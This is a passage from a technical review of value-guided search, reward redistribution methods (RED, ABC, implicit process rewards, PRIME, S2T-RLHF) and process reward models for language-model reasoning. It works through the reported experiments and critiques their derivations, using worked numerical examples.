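| Value-Guided Search with a weighted vote | 45.7% |

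The abstract gives a budget of 64 for the last figure, but the results table gives 256. Voting accounts for most of the improvement over one response, and prefix scoring adds 2.5 points, or three problems out of 120. Wang and colleagues compare the 45.7% with the 41.0% scored by OpenAI's o3-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, at medium effort, but o3-mini had only one attempt per problem.

A further experiment by Wang and colleagues makes the small gain more credible. They ran the same search but chose blocks at random, keeping the weighted vote at the end. This did worse than the value-guided search at every budget they tried, and a mixture of random and value-guided searches performed roughly in between. The experiment isolates the effect of the information in the intermediate scores, and is close to the control that AdaSearch lacks.

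They also trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the same dataset, using only complete responses. Search with this model reached 42.3%, compared with 40.6% for a weighted vote without search. So an ordinary reward model can usefully score long blocks, though its scores were less useful than learned values.

The value model may partly be detecting rambling. Up to half of the unguided generator's responses hit the limit of 16,384 tokens, and search cut the average length from 12,793 tokens to 11,219. A value model that recognised only rambling would improve accuracy on such a generator, but it might help much less with one that usually finishes within the limit.

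### KARL: a value model for a search agent

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) applies Value-Guided Search to an agent already trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. The value model is a language model with 4 billion parameters. It learns from the trained agent's own runs to predict, after each token the agent wrote, whether the run will succeed. The loss excludes tokens returned by the search tool.

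At every step the agent proposes two candidates, which may be search queries, summaries of its work so far or final answers. The value model picks one, and the agent continues from there. The program runs this process several times in parallel, then takes the highest-scored answer or a weighted vote. The value model scores a query before the tool has run it, so its prediction has to account for whatever documents the tool might return.

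*KARL* compares this with a simpler method called parallel thinking, in which the agent makes several independent attempts, reads the answers and writes a final one. Parallel thinking improved results across the six kinds of task in the benchmark. The paper describes the value model's gains as more dependent on the task.

One likely reason is that the value model needs training on a success signal for each task, while parallel thinking needs no training. Another is that a value model can only choose among steps the agent has proposed, while an agent that reads several answers can combine them. On questions about internal company notes, the agent's final answer was better than any of its five attempts in 23.7% of cases.

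### A new generator needs new continuations

The training data for Value-Guided Search contains more than 30 billion tokens. The computation needed to generate text grows roughly in proportion to model size, so a 14-billion-parameter generator would need about nine times as much computation to produce the same number of tokens. *KARL* limits the computation by training its value model after reinforcement learning has finished. A critic can't be trained this way because it must be updated as the generator changes.

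It is less clear how much accuracy one loses by reusing an old value model. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on completions by the 1.5-billion-parameter model and used it to guide larger models from the same family.

| Generator | Samples | Majority vote | Value-Guided Search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% | 6.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% | 5.9 |
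| 14 billion parameters | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 1.4 |

The gain persists at 7 billion parameters but mostly disappears at 14 billion. On AIME 2025, guidance lowered the largest model's accuracy from 67.0% to 59.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that its reasoning no longer resembles the training data, and recommend new completions for more capable generators. But the number of samples also falls from row to row, so the mismatch may not explain the whole decline.

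Mudgal and colleagues got better results when they moved their CD-Q scorers to larger PaLM 2 models without retraining. Block-wise guidance matched best-of-N for both length and helpfulness. A reply's length or politeness probably depends less on the generator's ability than a proof's success does. These results suggest that a prefix score can be useful for generators other than the one that produced its training data. An opening that helps one model will often help another, even when their chances of success differ.

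### Search leads to unfamiliar text

Even with the right generator, the value model learns from unfiltered continuations. A search, however, keeps only the highest-scoring continuations and builds on them. After several rounds, it may hold text that the generator would rarely write by itself and that the value model has seen few examples of. Hariri and colleagues similarly point out that search produces its own distribution of responses, which depends on the scorer as well as the generator.

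The bound from controlled decoding gives an idea of how quickly small choices can add up to a large shift in the text. Choosing between two candidates shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of at most 0.19. An agent that does this at each of 50 steps, the limit for some of the runs that generated *KARL*'s training data, could shift it by up to 9.7. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 because guided models overfit noticeably beyond that point. The 9.7 figure is an upper bound, however, and the tasks are different.

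Value-Guided Search makes few choices per response, because a limit of 16,384 tokens and blocks of 4,096 allow at most four blocks. Wang and colleagues tried block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024 and found 4,096 best at all three budgets they tested. They suggest that shorter blocks did worse because an imperfect value model's errors build up when a search uses it too often. Shorter blocks also give the model less new text to score, which could explain the result too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

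### Search favours overrated candidates

Selection causes errors even on familiar text. Suppose a good candidate has a 0.6 chance of success and a weak one has 0.4, and the value model's score for each is too high or too low by 0.2 with equal probability. The search picks the good candidate 75% of the time. With eight more weak candidates, this falls to about 50%, even though the value model is just as accurate, because at least one of the nine weak candidates almost certainly gets a score that is too high.

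Yu and colleagues measured this in the OVM experiments by varying how many paths the search kept after each step, using 100 samples from Llama2-7B on GSM8K.

| Paths kept | Final accuracy | Correct solutions among the final candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no pruning) | 71.9% | 32.9% |
| 50 | 73.8% | 65.6% |
| 25 | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| 10 | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| 1 | 67.8% | 67.1% |

Pruning doubles the proportion of correct candidates but barely raises final accuracy, and keeping 10 paths or fewer gives worse results than no pruning. This may be because the search has already removed the wrong solutions that OVM scores low, so when OVM picks the final answer, the wrong solutions that remain are ones it scores too highly. A search that keeps very few paths also cannot recover from an early mistake.

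With 20 samples, keeping a single path scored 55.9%, compared with 65.5% for ranking complete solutions. Keeping a single path also scored 55.9% with 50 samples but 67.5% with 80, so something specific to the 20- and 50-sample runs may partly explain their low scores.

Wang and colleagues found that the method of choosing the final response matters in the same way. Search improved accuracy when it ended in a weighted vote, but they saw no benefit when it returned the response with the highest value. An overrated response can win alone if the highest value decides, but in a vote it needs other responses with the same answer. In one of their examples, the value model assigned 0.337 to a block with a critical algebraic mistake, a higher value than it assigned to blocks with more obvious faults, apparently because the surrounding reasoning was coherent.

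None of these experiments directly measures the error in the predicted values during a search. One could measure this error by sampling 32 fresh completions from each prefix the search kept and comparing their success rate with the predicted value. Doing the same for a random sample of all the candidates in the same round would help separate the two sources of error. If the values are too high only for the kept prefixes, the latest selection is the main cause. If they are too high for the random sample as well, the value model is inaccurate on the text that earlier rounds produced.

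## Spreading the final reward over tokens

A value model learns from continuations that have to be sampled and graded, often again for each new generator. Reward redistribution skips this step. It divides the score of a complete response among the tokens, on the view that the score already contains the information about which tokens mattered. Most of these methods are used in training, where the response is finished before its score is divided.

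### RUDDER and return equivalence

The idea comes from RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019 for reinforcement learning tasks whose rewards arrive late. As Zhang summarises it, RUDDER trains a sequence model to predict the final reward from each partial run and credits every step with the change in that prediction:

c_t = R̂(s_t) − R̂(s_(t−1)),

where s_t is the run up to and including step t. If picking up a key raises the predicted reward from 0.2 to 0.7, that step earns 0.5, even if the door it opens is hundreds of steps away.

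The justification for spreading the reward is return equivalence. Two reward schemes are return-equivalent if they differ only in how they distribute rewards over time and give every policy the same expected total. The goal of training is to maximise this total, so the same policies are best under both schemes. This is true of any division of the final reward, including one that gives the whole reward to the first token. Return equivalence does not guarantee that the division finds the decisive steps, or that a particular training algorithm still moves towards the goal.

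### RED: differences between prefix scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply RUDDER's formula to language models without training a predictor. RED runs an ordinary reward model's existing output layer at every token and rewards each token with the change in score:

c_t = r(s_t) − r(s_(t−1)),

where s_0 is the prompt alone and s_T the complete response. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 4 and the generator answers with four tokens, "It", "is", "68" and the end marker. The reward model gives the prompt 0.5.

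| Token | Score after the token | Token's reward | Reward remaining from this token on |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| is | 0.7 | +0.3 | 1.6 |
| 68 | 1.6 | +0.9 | 1.3 |
| End marker | 2.0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |

The four rewards sum to 1.5, the final score of 2.0 minus the prompt's 0.5, because every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so subtracting it doesn't affect which response is best.

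RED relies on prefix scores, which training on complete responses leaves arbitrary. Under some conditions, these scores do no systematic harm even when they are meaningless.

### Why meaningless scores can be harmless

The last column of the table has a simple formula. Without discounting, the reward remaining from token t is

G_t = c_t + c_(t+1) + … + c_T = r(s_T) − r(s_(t−1)).

The first term is the final score. The second depends only on the prefix that existed before the generator chose token t. The policy gradient multiplies G_t by ∇ log π(a_t | s_(t−1)), the direction that makes the chosen token more likely, and averages over the tokens the generator might choose. The prefix score is the same for all of them, so it comes outside the average and multiplies

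The probabilities that the policy π assigns to all tokens a in a state s sum to 1, so the expected gradient of the log-probability under π is zero: Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0, where the sums are over all tokens a.

The prefix score is thus a baseline, and it drops out of the average update whatever its value.

We can check this in the example by replacing the three intermediate scores with 5, −3 and 10. The token rewards become +4.5, −8, +13 and −8, which make no sense as credit for individual tokens, and the reward remaining from "68" becomes 5. If the generator had written "64" and ended with a final score of −1, the reward remaining from "64" would have been −1 + 3 = 2. With the sensible scores, the two figures were 1.3 and −1.7, so the figure for the correct token is 3 higher in both cases.

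The prefix scores do change the variance of the updates. If they track the value function, they make the updates less noisy by removing the part of the final score that was already predictable. Scores that vary at random add noise, so training needs more samples to average it out.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through potential-based reward shaping, a theorem from 1999. Under this theorem, adding the change in any function of the state to the rewards doesn't change the best policy. RED fits the theorem if that function is the reward model's score for unfinished text and zero for finished text. Each of RED's rewards depends only on the state and the chosen token, as the derivation requires, because the current prefix contains the previous one. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the rewards as non-Markovian, because each one depends on both prefixes.

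Their proof has an awkward consequence. PPO subtracts a critic's prediction of the remaining reward. Under RED an accurate critic predicts V(s) − r(s), so the advantage of a token is

( R − r(s) ) − ( V(s) − r(s) ) = R − V(s),

and the prefix scores have disappeared altogether. Once the critic is accurate, RED changes nothing. Any benefit has to come from the period when the critic is still wrong.

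### Discounting and truncated estimates

With a discount factor γ below 1, later rewards count for less, so the two appearances of each intermediate score no longer cancel. A fraction 1 − γ of the score is left over, which gives the generator extra reward for passing through high-scoring prefixes. With γ = 0.99, a response whose score stays at 5 for 100 tokens gets about 3.2 in extra reward. Using γ r(s_t) − r(s_(t−1)) as each token's reward while the text is unfinished restores the cancellation. Li and colleagues set γ to 1, so they don't have this problem.

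They do truncate. PPO usually estimates advantages with generalised advantage estimation, which gives less weight to events further ahead. If U is the critic's prediction, set to zero once the response has ended, then

δ_t = c_t + U(s_t) − U(s_(t−1)) and Â_t = δ_t + λ δ_(t+1) + λ² δ_(t+2) + …

At λ = 1, the sum is the full remaining reward minus U(s_(t−1)), and the baseline argument holds. The RED experiments used λ = 0.95, which weights a change 20 tokens later at 36% and one 100 tokens later at 0.6%. At this λ, ordinary PPO with an untrained critic passes almost none of the final reward back to the opening of a long response. RED instead credits the opening tokens with changes in the reward model's score over the next few dozen tokens. This speeds up early training if those changes are informative, but otherwise the generator learns from noise that no longer cancels on average.

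Substituting RED's reward into δ_t shows what the method amounts to. For every token before the last,

δ_t = ( U(s_t) + r(s_t) ) − ( U(s_(t−1)) + r(s_(t−1)) ),

and at the last token R takes the place of the first bracket. This is the estimate that ordinary PPO would make with U + r as its critic. RED with a critic that starts near zero therefore begins like ordinary PPO with a critic copied from the reward model, which is already a common way to start one. Comparing those two set-ups would show whether RED offers more than a good starting point.

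### ABC: attention weights as shares

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score by a different rule, called attention-based credit or ABC. A transformer builds its internal state at the last token from a weighted mixture of information at all the tokens up to that point. ABC takes these attention weights from the reward model's last layer, averages them over the layer's parallel heads, and uses them as shares α_t that sum to 1. Each token earns

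c_t = α_t · R.

In practice, ABC combines this spread-out reward with the usual reward R at the end. ABC never scores a prefix, and it needs hardly any extra computation because the reward model computes the weights anyway.

Chan and colleagues claim that ABC is equivalent to potential-based shaping and so leaves the best policy unchanged. The token rewards do sum to R, so by return equivalence the best policy for the total is the same. The update that PPO makes is another matter. The reward remaining from token t is

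G_t = R − R · (α_1 + … + α_(t−1)).

The subtracted term contains the final score, and the reward model computes the weights only after it has read the whole response. The score and the weights can both depend on token t and everything after it, so the term is not a baseline. The shaping theorem does not cover the term either, because it requires a function of the current state.

Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is always the same. The second is either A, for a final score of 1, or B, for a final score of 0.8. The attention weights on the two tokens are 0.8 and 0.2 in the response with A, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the response with B. A therefore receives a reward of 0.2, and B receives 0.72. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onward, so A gets no credit for the 0.8 assigned to the first token, and PPO makes B more likely even though A gives the better response.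 Even a perfect critic can't fix this, because A and B follow the same prefix and the critic subtracts the same value from both.

Crediting every token with the full total would remove the error, but the reward would no longer be divided among the tokens. Even equal shares have a milder version of the problem. If each of T tokens receives R/T, the amount assigned before token t depends on the response's final length, so the generator's later choices about length affect the credit for token t.

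### RED and ABC in training

Chan and colleagues reported faster and more stable training than with a single final reward. Li and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary PPO on Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers to chat prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer and how often it preferred the answer from the fine-tuned model that training started from.

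| Base model | Training | Average reward | GPT-4 wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | PPO | 1.46 | 33.5% / 31.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | ABC | −0.43 | 28.5% / 31.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | RED | 3.48 | 59.5% / 20.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | PPO | 3.97 | 38.0% / 25.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | ABC | 2.48 | 28.0% / 52.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | RED | 5.63 | 44.5% / 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 4.16 | 28.5% / 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RED | 4.50 | 33.5% / 28.5% |

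ABC did worse than plain PPO on both models, as one would expect if the way it divides the reward among tokens distorts the update. Li and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, that the attention weights fail to capture the true credits. However, on Reddit summaries with LLaMA-7B, ABC had a lower reward than PPO but a higher GPT-4 win rate, 60.5% against 56.5%.

RED raised the reward for every model in the table, but in GPT-4's evaluation it clearly improved on PPO only for LLaMA-7B. For the two newer models, the margin of wins over losses was about the same with and without RED. RED did better when GPT-4 compared it directly with PPO, winning 41.0% to 29.0% for LLaMA3-8B on Nectar and 51.5% to 46.0% on the summaries. RED also moved the generator further from the reference model early in training, so some of the extra reward may come from larger updates rather than better credit assignment.

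In a robustness test in the same paper, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward, so that the sum stayed the same. RED still beat ordinary PPO. The noise added before a token is unrelated to that token, so its effect on the full remaining reward averages out, as a baseline's does. The test therefore supports the baseline argument. Li and colleagues take it as evidence that even a poor division can work, but it leaves open whether RED's rewards go to the right tokens. Twenty annotators judged 97% of RED's token rewards reasonable when they looked at the most important words, but they had no other division to compare them with.

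### Implicit process rewards: a ratio of two language models

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, build the division into the reward model itself. They start with a reference language model π_ref, train a copy π_θ, and define the score of a complete response as

r(y) = β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where β sets the scale. Training needs labels only for complete responses. With preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss on this score is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a generator without a separate reward model. With right-or-wrong labels, the loss makes σ(r(y)) predict whether the answer is correct.

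The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum and each token gets

c_t = β log( π_θ(a_t | s_(t−1)) / π_ref(a_t | s_(t−1)) ).

If the reference model assigns "68" and "64" a probability of 0.5 each, the trained model assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, and β is 1, then the reward is log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 for "68" and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for "64".

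The running total of these rewards also has a definite meaning. A model's probability of a prefix s is the sum of its probabilities for all the complete responses that begin with s. The definition of r gives π_θ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so

π_θ(s) = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = π_ref(s) · E[ exp(r(y)/β) | s ],

where the sum runs over those responses and the expectation is over completions of s by the reference model. Dividing by π_ref(s) and taking logarithms gives

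β log( π_θ(s) / π_ref(s) ) = β log E[ exp(r(y)/β) | s ].

The right-hand side is called a soft value. It gives more weight to high-scoring completions than an ordinary expected reward does, and β controls how much more. A token's reward is the change in soft value that the token causes. The scores of all complete responses determine the soft values of prefixes, whereas an ordinary reward model's prefix scores are arbitrary.

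### What the soft value assumes

The derivation is exact, but it requires both models to assign probabilities that sum to 1 over finished responses. A length limit that cuts responses off violates this requirement. The reference model must also give nonzero probability to everything the trained model might write.

The expectation is over the reference model's completions, which may differ from those of the generator in use. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-ratio of a small tuned model and its untuned version to guide a larger generator through a tree search. On summarisation, this raised Llama3-8B's score from 1.89 to 2.19. The prefix scores in that search are soft values for the small model's continuations, although the large model writes the text. Like other transferred scores, they can still rank openings usefully.

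The r in the formula is the score the trained model implies, which may differ from the reward one cares about. To recover a true reward R, training would have to reach π*, the ideal policy for R under a penalty of strength β for straying from the reference. Ding and colleagues give the relation as R(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). They drop the last term, the soft value of the prompt, because it doesn't affect the choice between responses to the same prompt. When this term is included, the running total is the soft value of the prefix minus that of the prompt.

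Comparing scores across prompts does require the missing term. The running total is always zero at the prompt, so the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's responses must equal 1. The average of r(y) is therefore at most zero. Even on a problem the reference model always solves, its responses can't all score high, so a fixed threshold for abandoning a response would treat easy and hard problems alike.

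### From implicit scores to PRIME

Yuan and colleagues tested their models by using them to choose among complete solutions to competition mathematics problems. They reported better results than a process reward model that learned from sampled continuations, with less than 1/38 of its training data. However, this test gives little information about how well the models score prefixes, where implicit scores had mixed results against TCRM.

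*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduces PRIME, which uses these scores to train a generator. The generator writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. PRIME updates the implicit reward model on those results, so the reward model stays current as the generator changes, without needing step labels. It then adds the token rewards to the checked outcome and compares each solution with the others for the same problem. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRIME reached the same training reward as an outcome-only run about 2.5 times as fast, and its final reward was 6.9% higher.

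The baseline argument limits how much of the speed can be explained by better knowledge of which tokens mattered. Like RED's rewards, the implicit rewards are differences between successive running totals. Without discounting, the rewards from token t onward therefore sum to r(y) minus a term that depends only on the prefix. Apart from the effect of normalising rewards within a group, PRIME's average update is the same as if it gave a single reward of R + r(y) at the end. Dividing the reward over tokens can reduce noise, and r(y) can add information by distinguishing between solutions that are all right or all wrong. A run that gave R + r(y) only at the end would separate these two effects.

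### S2T-RLHF: sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that dividing a noisy score too finely can make training less stable. People judge responses by their sentences, so S2T-RLHF first divides the reward among sentences and only then among the tokens of each one:

1. It makes up to three variants of each sentence by deleting one word at a time, usually a content word.
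2. It scores the complete response with each variant in place and records how much the score changes.
3. From these changes it estimates each sentence's influence, and a procedure borrowed from bargaining theory turns the influences into positive shares that sum to 1.
4. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

Every text that the reward model scores here is a complete response with a word missing, so the method avoids prefix scores. In practice, though, it doesn't pay out the token rewards. It computes one advantage A for the whole response and rescales it for each token:

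A_t = A · [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip( w_t / w̄ ) ],

where w_t is the token's share, w̄ is the average share, clip keeps the ratio within fixed limits, and λ now sets the strength of the adjustment. With positive limits, every token of a response is pushed in the same direction. If a solution fails because of one wrong number, training also makes the correct lines before it less likely, only by a different amount.

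The shares come from the whole response, so the baseline argument doesn't apply to them either. Suppose a token leads equally often to responses with A = +1 and A = −1, so its true advantage is zero. If its multiplier is 1.5 in the good responses and 0.5 in the bad ones, its average credit is +0.5. Clipping limits this error but does not remove it.

The network in the fourth step trains jointly with the generator on the policy loss, which Chen and colleagues write as the average of −A_t log π(a_t | s_(t−1)). This raises another doubt, because when a response has a positive advantage, the network can lower the loss by moving weight to tokens that are already likely, whether or not they contributed to the score. Pretraining the network did not improve stability, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the bounded structure of the division, not the network's capacity.

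The evidence that S2T-RLHF makes training more stable is mixed. Across three runs of each method on Gemma-2-9B, the average change in the training objective between measurements in the first 1,000 steps was 0.0113 with ordinary training and 0.0010 with S2T-RLHF, but the reported spreads, 0.034 and 0.013, are larger than the averages. The variance of the reward scores was higher with S2T-RLHF than with ordinary training, both early and late. In one illustrative run with a higher learning rate, the reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of training under both ABC and SCAR, but not under S2T-RLHF. SCAR is a 2025 method that divides the reward according to Shapley values, which measure each part's average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

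In preference tests, S2T-RLHF beat ordinary training more consistently than it beat the rival methods ABC and SCAR. Judged by a separate reward model, it beat ordinary training on all five datasets tested, by 51.1% to 39.5% on HH-RLHF, but lost to ABC on two datasets and to SCAR on one. Judged by GPT-4o-mini, with smaller Gemma and Qwen generators, it beat all three.

Chen and colleagues also replaced one part of the division at a time and compared each version with ordinary training.

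| Division among sentences | Division within a sentence | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Learned network | 53.3% | 38.3% |
| Equal | Learned network | 51.4% | 38.8% |
| By length | Learned network | 51.1% | 41.3% |
| Bargaining | Equal | 48.5% | 39.1% |

The full method takes 21.2 seconds per training step, including 8.8 seconds to estimate the sentences' influence, compared with 11.7 seconds for ordinary training. Giving every sentence an equal share of the reward avoids that estimate and keeps most of the advantage over ordinary training.

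## Scoring each reasoning step

Dividing the final reward among the steps cannot reveal a mistake that did not affect it. Suppose a generator computing 17 × 24 writes 17 × 4 = 64, but then adds 340 + 68 and answers 408. An answer checker gives the solution full marks, and the reward does not show that one line is false. Supporters of process supervision conclude that each step needs its own label. A step is usually a line or short paragraph, long enough for a reader to check and short enough to locate an error.

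### Human labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels. It covers about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step. A process reward model fine-tuned from GPT-4 then learned to predict each step's label from the text up to the end of that step.

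Most of the solutions the labellers saw had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation with smaller models, Lightman and colleagues estimated that selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

The trained model picked one of 1,860 solutions to each problem, and its choice was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions, with 100 solutions each, it was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also trained small models on identical solutions, labelled by the large process model. The small models trained on step labels did better than those trained on final-answer labels at every dataset size.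 Uesato and colleagues had found no such advantage on school mathematics in 2022, possibly because they had far fewer step labels.

These older results all come from choosing among complete solutions, so they don't show how well the step scores guide a search through unfinished ones.

### Labels from rollouts and from a judging model

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the labellers with rollouts, which are completions sampled from the end of each step and checked by a program. Each step's label is either the proportion of its completions that succeed (a soft label) or a yes-or-no value based on that proportion (a hard label). Reinforcement learning with these step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

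A third source of labels is a language model acting as a judge. It checks the solution's reasoning paragraph by paragraph and stops at the first error, much as PRM800K's labellers did.

People and judging models assess whether a step is sound, while rollouts estimate its value. A person marks the step containing the wrong "64" as negative, even though the generator goes on to repair half of these errors. If a developer samples eight completions from that step and calls it correct when any of them succeeds, the step passes with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. Sampling more completions makes the wrong label more likely. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a correct step leads to success only 10% of the time, all eight completions fail 43% of the time, and the step gets a negative label.

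Human labels can also mix the two meanings. *AutoPRM* (2024) adopts a definition from Uesato and colleagues that counts a step as a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect or if it makes the right solution unreachable without a revision. Under this definition, the dead-end step 1 + 1 = 2 in the Game of 24 would count as an error even though the arithmetic is correct.

### ProcessBench and the Qwen study

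Measuring the effect of this confusion requires testing the step labels themselves. *ProcessBench* (2024) provides 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, a model must find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on error-free ones. A model that finds the first error in 78.7% of the flawed solutions and correctly reports no error in 97.9% of the others scores 87.3. A model that never reports an error scores 0.

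The benchmark also confirms that a solution can contain mistakes and still reach the correct answer. Among its solutions with a correct answer, the share containing a flawed step rises from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team at Alibaba trained 7-billion-parameter models on labels from each source. The last column gives the models' average accuracy when choosing among eight complete solutions.

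| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judging model (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the fewest samples. The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison, since they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. The order is almost reversed in the last column, but the differences there are small, and a majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all four models.

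The failures of the rollout-trained models fit the difference in meaning. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on Qwen's rollouts accepted only 54.4% of error-free solutions, compared with 95.4% for the model trained on the judge's labels. On hard problems, rollouts from correct steps often end in wrong answers, so a model trained on them learns to give those steps low scores. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite problem. It accepted 95.0% of the error-free solutions but found only 4.0% of the errors.

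Solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step are a better test, because rollouts from the flawed step also have a fair chance of succeeding. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 1.2% of the 259 such cases from Omni-MATH, while the model trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the rollout labels and the judge's labels put its first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A model trained on this filtered data did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on the rollout labels for the full dataset, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full dataset.

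The team also compared hard and soft labels on a larger dataset, which the filter cut from 3 million samples to 1.5 million. Hard labels were clearly better after filtering, though the choice had hardly mattered before. The best rule was to label a step correct if any of its eight completions succeeded. This makes sense if the aim is to judge soundness, because a soft label of 0.3 on a correct step teaches the model that the step is doubtful. The filter also removes many of the repaired errors that the lenient rule would label correct.

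### How uncertain is a rollout label?

Even as an estimate of value, a rollout label is rough. If three of eight completions succeed, the estimate is 3/8 = 0.375, with a standard error of

√(0.375 × 0.625 / 8) ≈ 0.17.

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.76. The change from one step to the next is even more uncertain. If both estimates have this error, their difference has a standard error of about 0.24, so a step that lowers the generator's chance of success by a fifth can easily look like an improvement. Reducing the standard error of a single label to 0.05 would take about 94 completions.

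*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* introduces BetaPRM, which predicts how uncertain a step's value is as well as the value itself. For each step it outputs a Beta distribution, a bell-shaped, flat or U-shaped curve over probabilities between 0 and 1. The curve has a mean μ, which serves as the score, and a concentration κ, which is high when the curve is narrow. Its standard deviation is

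σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) ).

The training data record how many of 16 completions from each prefix succeeded. The loss is the negative log of the probability of that count under the predicted curve, assuming that a single success probability is drawn from the curve and each of the 16 completions then succeeds independently with that probability.

Suppose μ = 0.5. If κ = 2, the curve is flat and every count from 0 to 16 has probability 1/17, for a loss of 2.8. If κ is very large, the curve is narrow and centered on one half. A count of 8 then gives a loss of only 1.6, but a count of 2 gives a loss of 6.3. A narrow curve therefore reduces the loss only where the model's predictions tend to be right. An additional penalty discourages high concentration where μ differs from the observed ratio.

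The paper argues that standard training forces a model to fit a noisy ratio as if it were exact. I think this overstates the problem. With K successes in N completions, the usual cross-entropy loss is

−(K/N) log p − (1 − K/N) log(1 − p),

which, apart from a constant, is the negative log-probability of K successes divided by N. Its best prediction is the average success rate, so the noise in individual labels cancels over enough similar prefixes. The real addition is κ, which a single predicted probability cannot express.

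BetaPRM chose better solutions than a standard process reward model on four benchmarks of maths problems with images. With 16 candidates per problem, its average gain ranged from 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points across four base models. The selection rules also differed, since BetaPRM penalised solutions with many uncertain steps while the standard model averaged its scores. BetaPRM detected wrong steps about as well as the standard model, as one would expect from a method that estimates the same value more carefully.

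The uncertainty also helps decide when to stop sampling. The program starts with a small batch of solutions and stops if the leading solution's pessimistic score is above every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise it cuts another strong solution at a weak or uncertain step and writes new continuations from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, with slightly higher accuracy on all four benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on every benchmark when a standard model guided the same procedure, using √(μ(1 − μ)) in place of learned uncertainty.

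### Minimum, product or last score

Choosing between complete solutions requires a single score for each, and how the step scores are combined should depend on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps were, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Taking the minimum instead scores a solution by its weakest step. If each score is a value, the last one can serve as the solution's score because it already accounts for everything written so far.

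| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.70, 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If these scores are values, A is the better choice, because it began with even odds of being right and is now almost certainly right. Multiplying the scores penalizes A for early doubt that later steps have resolved. If the scores are probabilities that each step is correct, A's doubtful first step still counts against it, and the two solutions are about equal.

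The product also falls as a solution gets longer. Ten steps scored 0.98 each give 0.82, and forty give 0.45. Lightman and colleagues noticed this bias against longer solutions but found it had little practical effect. Choosing solutions by the product solved 78.2% of their problems, compared with 77.6% for the minimum.

The Qwen team reports that the last score works best for models trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum for models trained on human or judge labels. But in its detailed results, the product gave higher average accuracy than the last score for three public models trained on rollout labels (64.2%, 64.2% and 64.9%, against 64.1%, 63.9% and 63.1%). The argument from what the scores mean is sound, but real models' scores don't match either definition closely enough for it to settle the choice.

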